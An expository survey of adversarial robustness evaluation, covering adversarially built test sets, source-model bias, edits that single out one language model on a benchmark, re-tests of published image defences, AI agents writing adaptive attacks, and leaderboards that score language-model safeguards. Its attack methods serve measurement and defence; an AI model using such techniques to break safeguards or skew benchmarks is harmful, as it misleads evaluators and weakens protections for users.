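These checks removed about 90% of the machine-made items. According to the paper's abstract, those items changed the original meaning or misled annotators, but the paper's own breakdown shows that most of them failed the automatic checks before anyone read them. Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level items that reached them, depending on the task.

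Some odd items passed the human check, such as the question "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?", where "infected" replaced "influenced". About 35% of the final test items skipped this check because they came from existing hand-made sets or only added supposedly harmless text, such as a random web address.

At the published pay rates, five judgements cost $0.40 to $1.00 per item, or roughly $1 to $3 for each item that people accepted. The resulting test set has 4,978 items and is the same for every entrant. Wang and colleagues keep it hidden and run submitted models on it through the platform CodaLab. This makes the altered sentences hard to leak, but most of the original sentences are public, along with their answers, so a developer could train on them.

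### Natural items that a model gets wrong

A designer can also select unaltered items that a source model misclassifies. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) did this with photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The figures below are for dragonflies.

1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs that users of a nature website had labelled as dragonflies.
2. They ran two versions of the ResNet-50 classifier on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925.
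3. They limited each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, to 15 images, which left 1,452.
4. They chose 80 clear photographs by hand.

The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% of the usual images in these classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 correctly labeled 2.2% of ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121, a different design, also scored about 2%, while DeiT-base, a larger and newer design, scored 28.2%. The researchers estimate that people score about 90%. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, to 1.7%, so the test measures something other than resistance to small pixel changes.

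Most of the work in building ImageNet-A was checking the images, which took graduate students several months after they had memorised the classes. Every entrant is tested on the same photographs, but these are public and may be in a model's training data. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the other 20% below 2%, so training on similar images didn't help that network. Memorising the test images themselves could still raise a model's score.

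For text, *SWAG* (2018) and its successor *HellaSwag* (2019) use adversarial filtering to choose the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. Each item describes a situation and asks what happens next. A language model writes many wrong endings. The designers train a classifier to detect them, replace the ones it detects easily, and repeat the process. In SWAG, the accuracy of four simple classifiers that used only stylistic features fell from 60% to nearly chance. HellaSwag used stronger models both to write the wrong endings and to detect them.

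AFLite filters an existing dataset and writes no new items. It uses the source model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and records how often they correctly classify each item they weren't trained on. It removes the items that nearly all of them get right and repeats until few such items remain. This requires only computing time, but nobody rechecks the labels. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted AFLite for test data by training the classifiers only on training items. The first round typically removed more than half of the test items.

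### People writing against a live model

In Adversarial NLI, people write items for natural language inference, a task in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A writer proposes a second sentence, sees the model's answer immediately and earns more for fooling it. Other annotators then check the labels of the items that fool the model. One premise describes a Slovak fashion model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the second sentence says that she lives in Italy. The premise doesn't settle this, but BERT and RoBERTa both labeled the pair a contradiction.

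The writers worked in three rounds, against BERT-Large in round one and RoBERTa-Large in rounds two and three. Before each round, the organisers retrained the model on everything collected so far. AdvGLUE includes 193 of the resulting items. Guessing would get about 33% of them right, but RoBERTa got 16.6% and the best of the ten systems Wang and colleagues tested got 29.0%.

Dynabench, the platform that ranks models by Dynascore, turned this kind of collection into a continuous process. Collecting examples this way is expensive. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) estimate that an inference item takes at least a minute to write and 45 seconds to label. At $15 an hour, an item with five labels would cost at least $1.20, before counting the attempts that fail to fool the model, which become more common as models improve.

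All entrants are tested on the same items once collection ends. Until then, the writers' tricks can leak, and if the source model runs on a company's servers, that company may be able to read every item before the test opens.

### Fresh attacks on every entrant

An organiser can instead store only the original items and attack each model as it arrives. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a tool for this, RobTest, described in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. It makes eight kinds of edit, including typos, lookalike characters, synonyms and irrelevant additions, and generates at least 100 versions of each item at each severity level.

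In one test, a RoBERTa model had 95.3% accuracy on unaltered examples. At the lightest level of rule-based edits, it got 90.1% of the altered versions right on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of items. RobTest starts with the score for the heaviest edits and repeatedly averages the result with the score for the next lighter level, so the lightest level makes up half of the final score. The model's final scores were 82.7 for average performance and 21.4 for the worst case.

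The weighting is a substitute for checking labels, since light edits are less likely to change the meaning. Annotators who reviewed the output of three common attacks found only 20.0% to 31.5% of the items valid. A model may be right to change its answer on an invalid item, but a worst-case score counts the item as a failure if a single invalid version gets a different answer.

The organiser applies the same procedure to every entrant, but the items differ because they are chosen for each entrant's weaknesses. There are no stored adversarial items to leak, although developers can train against a published attack. Every submission takes computing time to test. AddAny, another of Jia and Liang's attacks, can need thousands of queries per question. People would also have to check a new set of labels for each entrant.

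### Tests made of one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl object to selecting items that a source model fails mainly because this rewards models that are "different without being better". Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 items right, and a designer builds a test from the 200 it gets wrong. Model B gets 900 right, and all 100 of its errors are among A's 200. Model C gets 700 right, but its errors are unrelated to A's. On the new test, A scores 0%, B scores 50% and C scores about 70%. C wins although it is the worst of the three on the full set, because the test mainly measures how much a model's errors overlap with A's.

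Bowman and Dahl suggest that developers might exploit this by avoiding the source model's training data, so that their own models make different mistakes. Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. If the source model handles negation well, few items about negation remain, and an entrant that can't handle negation loses few points.

Jia and Liang's results with AddAny show how large the bias can be. AddAny adds ten words of gibberish, chosen by repeatedly querying one model. Jia and Liang ran it against four models, then measured every model's F1 score on every resulting set of items.

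| Model tested | Items made against single BiDAF | Items made against BiDAF ensemble | Items made against single Match-LSTM | Items made against Match-LSTM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single BiDAF | **4.8** | 25.0 | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 46.4 | **2.7** | 60.9 | 54.8 |
| Single Match-LSTM | 58.4 | 48.8 | **7.6** | 44.9 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 60.5 | 51.1 | 54.1 | **11.7** |

The four models scored between 71.4 and 80.0 on unaltered questions. On the adversarial examples, the model used to generate them always scored lowest, by at least 22 points, and the model most similar to it always scored second lowest. AddSent's grammatical sentences transferred much better between models, so they produced less bias against the source model.

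Phang and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale. They filtered four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the source, and ranked all 18 models on each result. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it was also the source. Most models had scored 80% to 90% on MNLI, an inference dataset, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest source model.

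Some of the reordering was probably noise, since a few items can move a model several places when all the scores are close to the 33% expected from guessing. But noise would have moved some models up on the tests they had filtered themselves, and none rose. The Adversarial NLI results fit the same pattern, with RoBERTa-Large scoring well below chance in the two rounds in which it was the source model, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues treat these results as weaker evidence because they involve so few source models.

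They also found that filtering tends to keep items with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each original test item in the two inference datasets, and the stronger the source model, the more these labellers had disagreed about the items that the filter kept. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled. If a strong model fails an item because the answer key is wrong, a filter that selects the model's failures will keep that item.

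### Several sources, repeated rounds and separate scores

Wang and colleagues reply that the bias disappears if items have to fool several source models. As evidence, they note that ELECTRA scored lower on AdvGLUE than RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa was a source model and ELECTRA was not. The table shows average scores for the six ordinary models they tested.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
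| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa (source) | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| BERT (source) | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |

The results show that the items transfer to other models, but not that source-model bias has been removed. ELECTRA's low average comes from two tasks on which it scored far below chance, and it beat RoBERTa on the other three. Scores fell more for BERT and RoBERTa, the two source designs, than for DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5, and RoBERTa fell behind T5. Source-model bias would produce this pattern, although BERT and RoBERTa may also just be less robust. The three source models are also closely related, so requiring an item to fool all of them selects for weaknesses of that model family.

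Collecting adversarial examples in repeated rounds helps if the source model changes between rounds, because then the examples don't all target the same model. Adversarial NLI used RoBERTa-Large in two of its three rounds, so its full set is still biased against that model. *HellaSwag* recommends benchmarks that evolve with the best models. The organiser then has to rerun old entrants on each new version, since scores from different versions aren't comparable.

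Wang and colleagues recommend reporting scores on ordinary and adversarial items separately, which accounts for skills the adversarial items don't test. A model that can't handle negation, for example, will lose points on the ordinary items even if no adversarial item tests negation. In the three-model example, readers would see that B scores 90% on ordinary items and C only 70%, but C would still rank first on the adversarial items.

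A more direct remedy is to score each model only on items made against unrelated models. In the AddAny table, this means leaving out items made against the single or ensemble version of the model's own design. The averages are then 57.9 for the BiDAF ensemble, 55.8 for the Match-LSTM ensemble, 53.8 for single BiDAF and 53.6 for single Match-LSTM. The models rank in the same order as on unaltered questions, except that two that had been 0.1 points apart swap places. The organiser must know which models are related, and the scoring is fair only if items made against different models are equally hard.

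Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary test sets and make them larger, harder and better labelled. They also see a place for occasional adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that each system fails. Searching separately for each system's failures avoids the bias of choosing items that one particular system fails.

### Edits that single out one model

An organiser could also use source-model bias on purpose. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, describes small edits to multiple-choice questions that change one target model's answer but not other models' answers. The search for these edits rejects any that affect a group of reference models.

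The researchers tried this on the development questions of MMLU with Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as targets. Target accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points, while the reference models lost at most 4 points. Models not used in the search lost at most 10. Smaller experiments with other questions, and with the commercial model Gemini-2.5-Flash as the target, gave similar results.

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) had earlier shown that such edits can reverse a ranking. Qwen2-7B originally led the smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 74% to 58%. After edits aimed at the larger model, it trailed by 58% to 62%. Edits could also raise a chosen model's score, from 81% to 86% in one experiment, but only if they substantially lowered at least one other model's score.

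Some of the edits may damage the questions. The workshop paper reports that Qwen3.5-9B often failed after coarse substitutions that corrupted key technical terms, while milder changes, such as near-synonyms and altered capitalization, were enough to make Gemma fail. But the other models still answered nearly as well as before, so most of the questions must have remained answerable.

A gap of 40 points is larger than almost any lead on a leaderboard, so whoever chooses the test items can choose which model loses. They can do this without changing the answer key, and each edit may look harmless on its own. Keeping the test hidden makes this harder for outsiders to notice. The targeted model's failures are real, but they are weak evidence of how robust it is relative to other models, because every model the researchers targeted had failures of this kind. A fair comparison requires searching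 equally hard for every entrant's failures, or not targeting any entrant.

Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits and regularly refreshed items. An auditor could run the items on models that had no part in building the test and look for one entrant whose loss is far larger than the rest. This would justify an investigation but would not prove manipulation, since the entrant may be fragile.

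### A protocol for an organiser

Suppose an organiser has 5,000 questions that have never appeared in a public benchmark and makes one adversarial version of each, which gives 5,000 pairs. Tran altered only the question and left the answer choices and answer key unchanged, which makes the two versions easy to compare.

The organiser names four source models from unrelated families before making any items, and randomly assigns each question to one of them. The attack gets the same number of tries on each question, and the organiser keeps its best attempt even if it fails. Whether a pair stays in the test therefore depends only on its label, and an entrant related to one source is handicapped on only about a quarter of the items.

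To check the labels, five people label each version of a question, and nobody sees both versions. A pair stays if at least four of the five people labelling each version answer correctly. At 45 seconds per judgement and $15 an hour, checking 5,000 pairs costs about $9,400. If people reject 60% of the pairs, in line with AdvGLUE, 2,000 remain.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) applies a similar check to medical advice. It compares language models' triage recommendations on original and reworded cases. It keeps a case only if the clinicians' majority verdict is the same for both versions, and recalculates the original score on those cases. In most comparisons, the models' scores fell nearly as much after this filtering as before, so changes in meaning could not explain the drop.

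For AI agents, a valid alteration must leave the task possible. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters one part of a task at a time, for instance by misspelling a function's name in the instructions while leaving the software unchanged. It then checks that the goal hasn't changed, the task still runs and at least one way to succeed remains. It scores the final answer or the final state of the system, so an agent that succeeds in a different way still gets credit.

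The organiser publishes 200 question pairs as examples and hides the other 1,800. Both versions of a question go on the same side of the split, along with any other questions about the same passage. Submitted models run on the organiser's machines. If a company only offers access to a model on its own servers, the organiser has to assume the company could have kept the questions.

**Scoring pairs.** Each pair has four possible outcomes. An entrant's results might look like this:

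| | Adversarial version right | Adversarial version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean version right** | 1,260 | 270 |
| **Clean version wrong** | 54 | 216 |

The entrant's clean accuracy is 85% (1,530 of 1,800), and its accuracy on the adversarial versions is 73%. It gets both versions right in 70% of pairs, which is the closest of the three figures to robust accuracy. The 12-point drop alone would not show that the entrant got exactly one version right in 324 pairs. The organiser publishes all three percentages and separate results for each source model. With 1,800 pairs, the order of two entrants near 70% means little unless they are about 2 points apart.

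Every six months, the organiser replaces half of the hidden pairs, using new source models, and reruns all entrants. Comparing scores on the old and new halves helps detect leaks. If most entrants do equally well on both but one does much better on the old half, that entrant may have trained on the old items. Each half has only 900 pairs, so a gap of less than about 4 points could be chance. The organiser publishes the retired pairs so that outsiders can check the labels and look for items that single out one model.

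Stored attacks understate a model's weakness, so the organiser also runs a fresh attack on the top few entrants, with the same limit on attempts for each. People then check the labels of the items each entrant failed, and the organiser counts a failure only if the attack did not change the correct answer.

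## Attacks on defences that had already been scored

When researchers attack published defences again, nearly all the robustness scores fall, some to zero. Often the original attack had failed for a technical reason and the model had never been robust. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues is one of those that remained robust, losing only about 3 points. Leaderboards are especially vulnerable to such errors because a badly inflated score can put a weak model in first place.

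### Re-tests from 2018 to 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness for all nine but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive an attack of a useful search direction. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. They did not refute the claims for the other two, which used adversarial training.

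Developers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and defeated all thirteen. They reported every defence they had selected, so the count doesn't leave out failed attacks. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence.

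One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores change too much. This catches standard attacks, which tend to produce images that are very close to a class boundary or classified with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues searched for images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Their first attempt reduced the detection rate from the published 71.4% to 17% or less, and an attack that also accounted for the noise reduced it to 0%.

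Croce and Hein instead ran one fixed attack, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They attacked a few models at two limits, which brought the total to 58 tests. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported in 57 of the tests, and a figure 0.03 points higher in the other. In 20 tests the drop was more than 10 points. Several developers never supplied their models, so the sample may make the field's defences look more robust than a complete one would.

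### How a hidden gradient stops an attack

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences at ICLR 2018, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros before the network processes it. With ten levels, the digits record whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. A value of 0.69 becomes 1111110000, and 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

Adversarial examples remain even though the encoding removes the gradient. Raising a pixel value of 0.69 by a tiny amount, such as 0.0001, leaves its code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. But the threat model allows changes of up to 0.031, and raising 0.69 to 0.71 flips a digit. If pixel values are evenly spread, more than half are close enough to a threshold for the attacker to flip a digit.

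The developers knew that ordinary gradient attacks wouldn't work, so they wrote one for the encoded digits. Athalye and colleagues wrote a better attack, which ran the real encoding to get the model's answer but replaced each sudden jump with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. The ramp's slope shows which way to push each pixel. This direction is only roughly right, so the attack takes more steps to compensate. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031.

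| Defence | Developers' attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | | 47% |

The combined defence was worse than adversarial training alone, although it had seemed far better. The developers had trained it against their own weak attack, and it never learned to resist a stronger one.

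Randomness can also hide a gradient. If a model resizes each image at random, the gradient from one run may be useless for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. Very long computations are a third cause of hidden gradients, because the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit on the way back to the input.

### One corrected score and a new ranking

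Croce and Hein's results include 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. The models' ranking by developer-reported accuracy and their ranking by accuracy under AutoAttack have a Kendall's tau of only 0.36. The table shows the five models with the highest reported scores.

| Reported rank | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
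| 2 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |

Suppose an organiser had published the reported scores and then corrected only the leader's, because a critic happened to attack that model. The leader would fall to 21st, and the model at 66.9%, whose score is even more inflated, would take first place. Correcting that score would put the model at 62.5% first. A small correction to that model's score, to 59.53%, would then drop it behind the model at 60.6%, which belongs far down the list. The right model would lead only after a fourth correction.

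Correcting scores one at a time also penalises whichever models attract critics. An organiser can avoid this by running the same attack on every entry before publishing any ranking.

### Warning signs

A faulty test often leaves traces in its own results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
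- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, when it could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The thermometer paper contained one of these signs. Images made against a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image change the outputs abruptly. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced it to 32.34%.

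*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains a checklist for developers and reviewers. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, a sound test includes adaptive attacks, uses varied attacks and verifies that each one has converged, meaning that more steps would no longer help. Carlini and colleagues want developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence, and to assume that the attacker knows how it works. Critics, in turn, must stay within the threat model claimed for the defence. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini suggests at least 1,000 steps and random starting points, whereas the original tests of k-Winners-Take-All had used 20 to 40 steps.

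Results without warning signs prove little, however. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the paper on the noise-based detector, partly because it reported few figures beyond the detection rates. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by planting adversarial examples in the model and checking whether the attack finds them. The tester retrains the network's last layer from scratch so that every input has a misclassified neighbour within the perturbation limit, which means that any failure to find one must be due to a weakness in the attack.

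### Fixed against adaptive testing

AutoAttack needs no tuning and was partly a response to the checklist, which even careful developers had trouble applying. It is still RobustBench's standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But AutoAttack can miss most of a model's weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. They built an adaptive attack in stages, using 100 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

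| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD against a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the model's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest gain in the middle rows came from removing the rule that combined the layers' predictions, because that rule hid the gradient. The attacker computed the input changes on a copy of the model without the rule, then used the changed inputs against the real model. The planted-example check would have revealed the problem, because the original attack passed it only 60% of the time.

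Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. One of the defence's developers found a bug in the first version of this re-test that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The corrected attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and runs the images through the original model.

A fixed attack treats every entry alike and anyone can repeat it, but developers can overfit to it without meaning to cheat. If they try twenty designs and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, they will tend to pick one on which AutoAttack works badly. A fixed attack may also be weaker than newer ones. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes an attack that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

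An adaptive attack gives a tighter bound, but then each entry faces a different attack. For k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy on one version, and Tramèr's adaptive attack left 0.16% on a similar one. If one entry keeps 55% after experts have spent a week attacking it, and another keeps 58% after an afternoon, nobody can say which is more robust. Athalye and colleagues object to limiting an attacker's computing power artificially, since a defence that is merely slow to attack isn't more robust. They are right that such a defence shouldn't be called more robust, but an organiser still has to set some limit, and the fairest is the same limit for every entry.

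The two methods work well together. An image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, so further attacks can never raise a score. The organiser can run the fixed attack on every entry, then run adaptive attacks on the leader and work downwards. The organiser can stop once an adaptively tested entry scores higher than every other entry's current score. An untried attack could still lower the winner's score.

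*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 defences for language models and found the same pattern, with none robust to strong adaptive attacks.

### Certified bounds as scores

A better attack can't lower a certified score. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than another model's accuracy under attack, their order is therefore permanent for that test set and threat model. This has happened at least once, when Croce and Hein tested nine classifiers of handwritten digits. The best had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and the runner-up had 92.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, so no future attack can change which is first.

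Such results are rare for harder images. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that models with proofs were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits. A certified score can be low because the model is weak or because the proof is loose, and a ranking doesn't show which. Ranking by certified score would also favour models that are easy to prove things about and give zero to an adversarially trained model without a proof.

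Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks. The model trains on noisy images, then classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and chooses the most common label. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that a small change to the image would not alter the result. Each answer takes far more computation because the model has to run so many times.

The software that checks the proofs can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed some in three established verifiers. An organiser who publishes certified scores should still attack the same images, because a successful attack on a certified image would reveal an error in the proof, the software or the attack.

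### Ranking the attacks

An organiser who settles on a fixed attack still has to choose which one and whose code to use. AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, ranks the attacks themselves. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and works as follows:

1. Each attack gets the same number of queries, counting both runs of the model and gradient calculations.
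2. The benchmark plots the model's remaining accuracy against the size of the allowed change.
3. It combines all the attacks into one curve that shows the lowest accuracy any of them achieved at each size.
4. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and the combined one. No gap gives a score of 1.
5. The final score is the average over the networks.

The attacks σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD (the PGD variant in AutoAttack) did consistently well. PDPGD needed less computation than APGD. VFGA was very fast but lost much of its effectiveness on more complex models. Different libraries' versions of APGD performed differently because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss, and some library attacks crashed or mixed up labels. Organisers should therefore publish an attack's exact code and version as well as its name.

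The ranking is a limited guide to new defences. The combined curve is only the best result so far, so an attack can score 1 and still miss adversarial examples that every other attack also missed. AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients, which fail when a defence hides its gradient. An attack's average over nine existing networks also can't show whether it will work on a new one with an unusual design.

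### AI agents as adaptive testers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. If that were still true, testing each serious entry would take an expert days. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it could greatly reduce that time.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 image defences. Of these, 51 use original code by their developers or other researchers, and 24 are tidy versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the defence's paper and code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return 1,000 altered images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

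| Agent | Course exercises defeated | Real defences defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.7 failed on most of the 51 real defences before it could begin the attack itself, according to the March 2025 version of the paper. It converted 31 into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities, and obtained a gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. When a defence hid its gradient, the agent never found the right fix. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. An organiser could remove some of these obstacles by requiring entries to run on current software and return class probabilities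 in a standard form.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so testing 100 entries would cost at most about $374 in model fees. These agents date from 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably defeat more of the real defences. The success rule is a little crude for a leaderboard, because Mądry's adversarially trained model keeps barely more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, and a slightly weaker model with real robustness would count as defeated.

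Work in 2026 has moved mostly to language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to existing attack programs wrote new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, and the paper argues that such automated searches should be the minimum test for any defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive benchmark, restored attack success against four of five defences that had withstood fixed attacks on the same model. But *APEX* (2026), a defence paper published in October, found that AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks when used with a different model. The paper left AutoDojo out of its adaptive tests for that reason.

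A short program can verify an agent's successful attack by checking that the altered inputs obey the limit and that the model gets them wrong. If the agent fails, the defence could be strong or the agent could have given up too early. Organisers can use agents to eliminate weak entries and keep their experts for those that survive.

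## Running leaderboards that score robustness

Public leaderboards that score robustness show large differences between models, including those of similar ability. Their scores are hard to compare because they use different units, such as dollars, the success rate of a single attempt, or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The choice of unit can change which model comes first. This evidence is observational because the operators rank whatever models developers release or submit.

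### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL started RobustBench in 2020. It ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and assumes a white-box attacker. It has separate rankings for L-infinity and L2 limits on the perturbation, and another for average accuracy under corruptions such as blur and noise. The researchers run the tests themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They also mark entries that used extra training data, which gives a clear advantage.

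Among earlier projects, DEEPSEC averaged results over several attacks, so a model that failed badly under one of them could still score well. RobustML collected developers' robustness claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but too few people volunteered.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence that often make attacks fail without making the model robust:

- classifiers whose gradient is zero for most inputs, such as those that use thermometer encoding
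- classifiers that use randomness when they label an image, because the same image can get different labels on different runs
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, because calculating a gradient through that step is very difficult or expensive

These rules also exclude some useful methods, including randomised smoothing, which needs random noise. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the ranking. They preferred reliable scores for some defences to inflated scores for all, and plan to relax the rules if someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded methods.

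Each entry has an AutoAttack score and a "best known" score, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against it. Anyone can submit a better attack, and AutoAttack displays a warning when its result looks unreliable. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known score of 66.56%, because its developers had run an additional attack. For the top three models, the two scores differed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Either AutoAttack was close to these models' true robust accuracy, or nobody had yet spent much time on an adaptive attack. Publishing the hours that outside experts have spent attacking each entry would help readers judge which explanation is right.

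### Slower progress on CIFAR-10

The table shows how the best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 has changed, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The first two rows come from Croce and Hein's tests and the others from RobustBench.

| Date | Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry's adversarially trained network | 44.04% |
| Early 2020 | Best of the 25 models in Croce and Hein's tests | 59.53% |
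| October 2020 | RobustBench leader | 65.88% |
| March 2021 | RobustBench leader | 66.58% |
| July 2026 | RobustBench leader | 75.28% |

Accuracy rose by about 22 points in a little over three years, then by about 9 points in the nearly six years that followed. New entries have also become less frequent. Croce and colleagues plotted 54 models from this ranking in 2021, and Bunzel's VanillaBench drew on 98 in 2026, so fewer than half of the entries arrived in the last five years.

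Models had not reached the limit set by clean accuracy, which was 92.23% for the 2021 leader, and Yang's measurements suggest that the images allow much higher scores. Scores may instead have levelled off because further gains need much larger networks and more data, or because researchers have moved on to language models. The record is consistent with either explanation, since both would produce a flat line.

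### Average and worst case over nine attacks

A RobustBench score measures robustness to only one kind of change. *MultiRobustBench* tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Three of the attacks limit how much pixel values can change, each using a different distance measure. The others warp the image, recolour it, alter its compressed JPEG form, or make changes that are small according to a model of human vision.

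Visitors can rank the models by average or worst-case performance, and the leader may depend on which they pick. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy under eight attacks and 5% under the ninth, while model B keeps 45% under all nine. A has the better average, at 54%, but B has the better worst case. An attacker who can use any of the nine methods will use the ninth against A, so B is safer against that attacker. The average is more informative for someone who expects a mixture of changes but doesn't expect anyone to search for the worst one.

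The site also lists what share of the nine attacks each model trained against. Without that column, a reader could take a high score as a sign of general robustness when the model had trained against the same attacks.

### Four leaderboards for language models

The main language-model leaderboards of 2026 test safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A model fails when it complies with such a request, so the scores resemble attack success rates more than robust accuracy.

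| Leaderboard | Operator | Models | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard (July) | FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | 4 | Cost of finding an attack that works reliably |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (December) | Gray Swan, a security company | 54 | Chance that a single attempt succeeds |
| Safety Index (December) | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company | 56 | Refusals of harmful requests, averaged with answers to harmless ones |
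| Agent safety board (December) | Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena | 15 | Share of runs in which an agent helps with a harmful request |

The Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks, and its row describes the two on chemical and biological weapons.

### The price of a reliable attack

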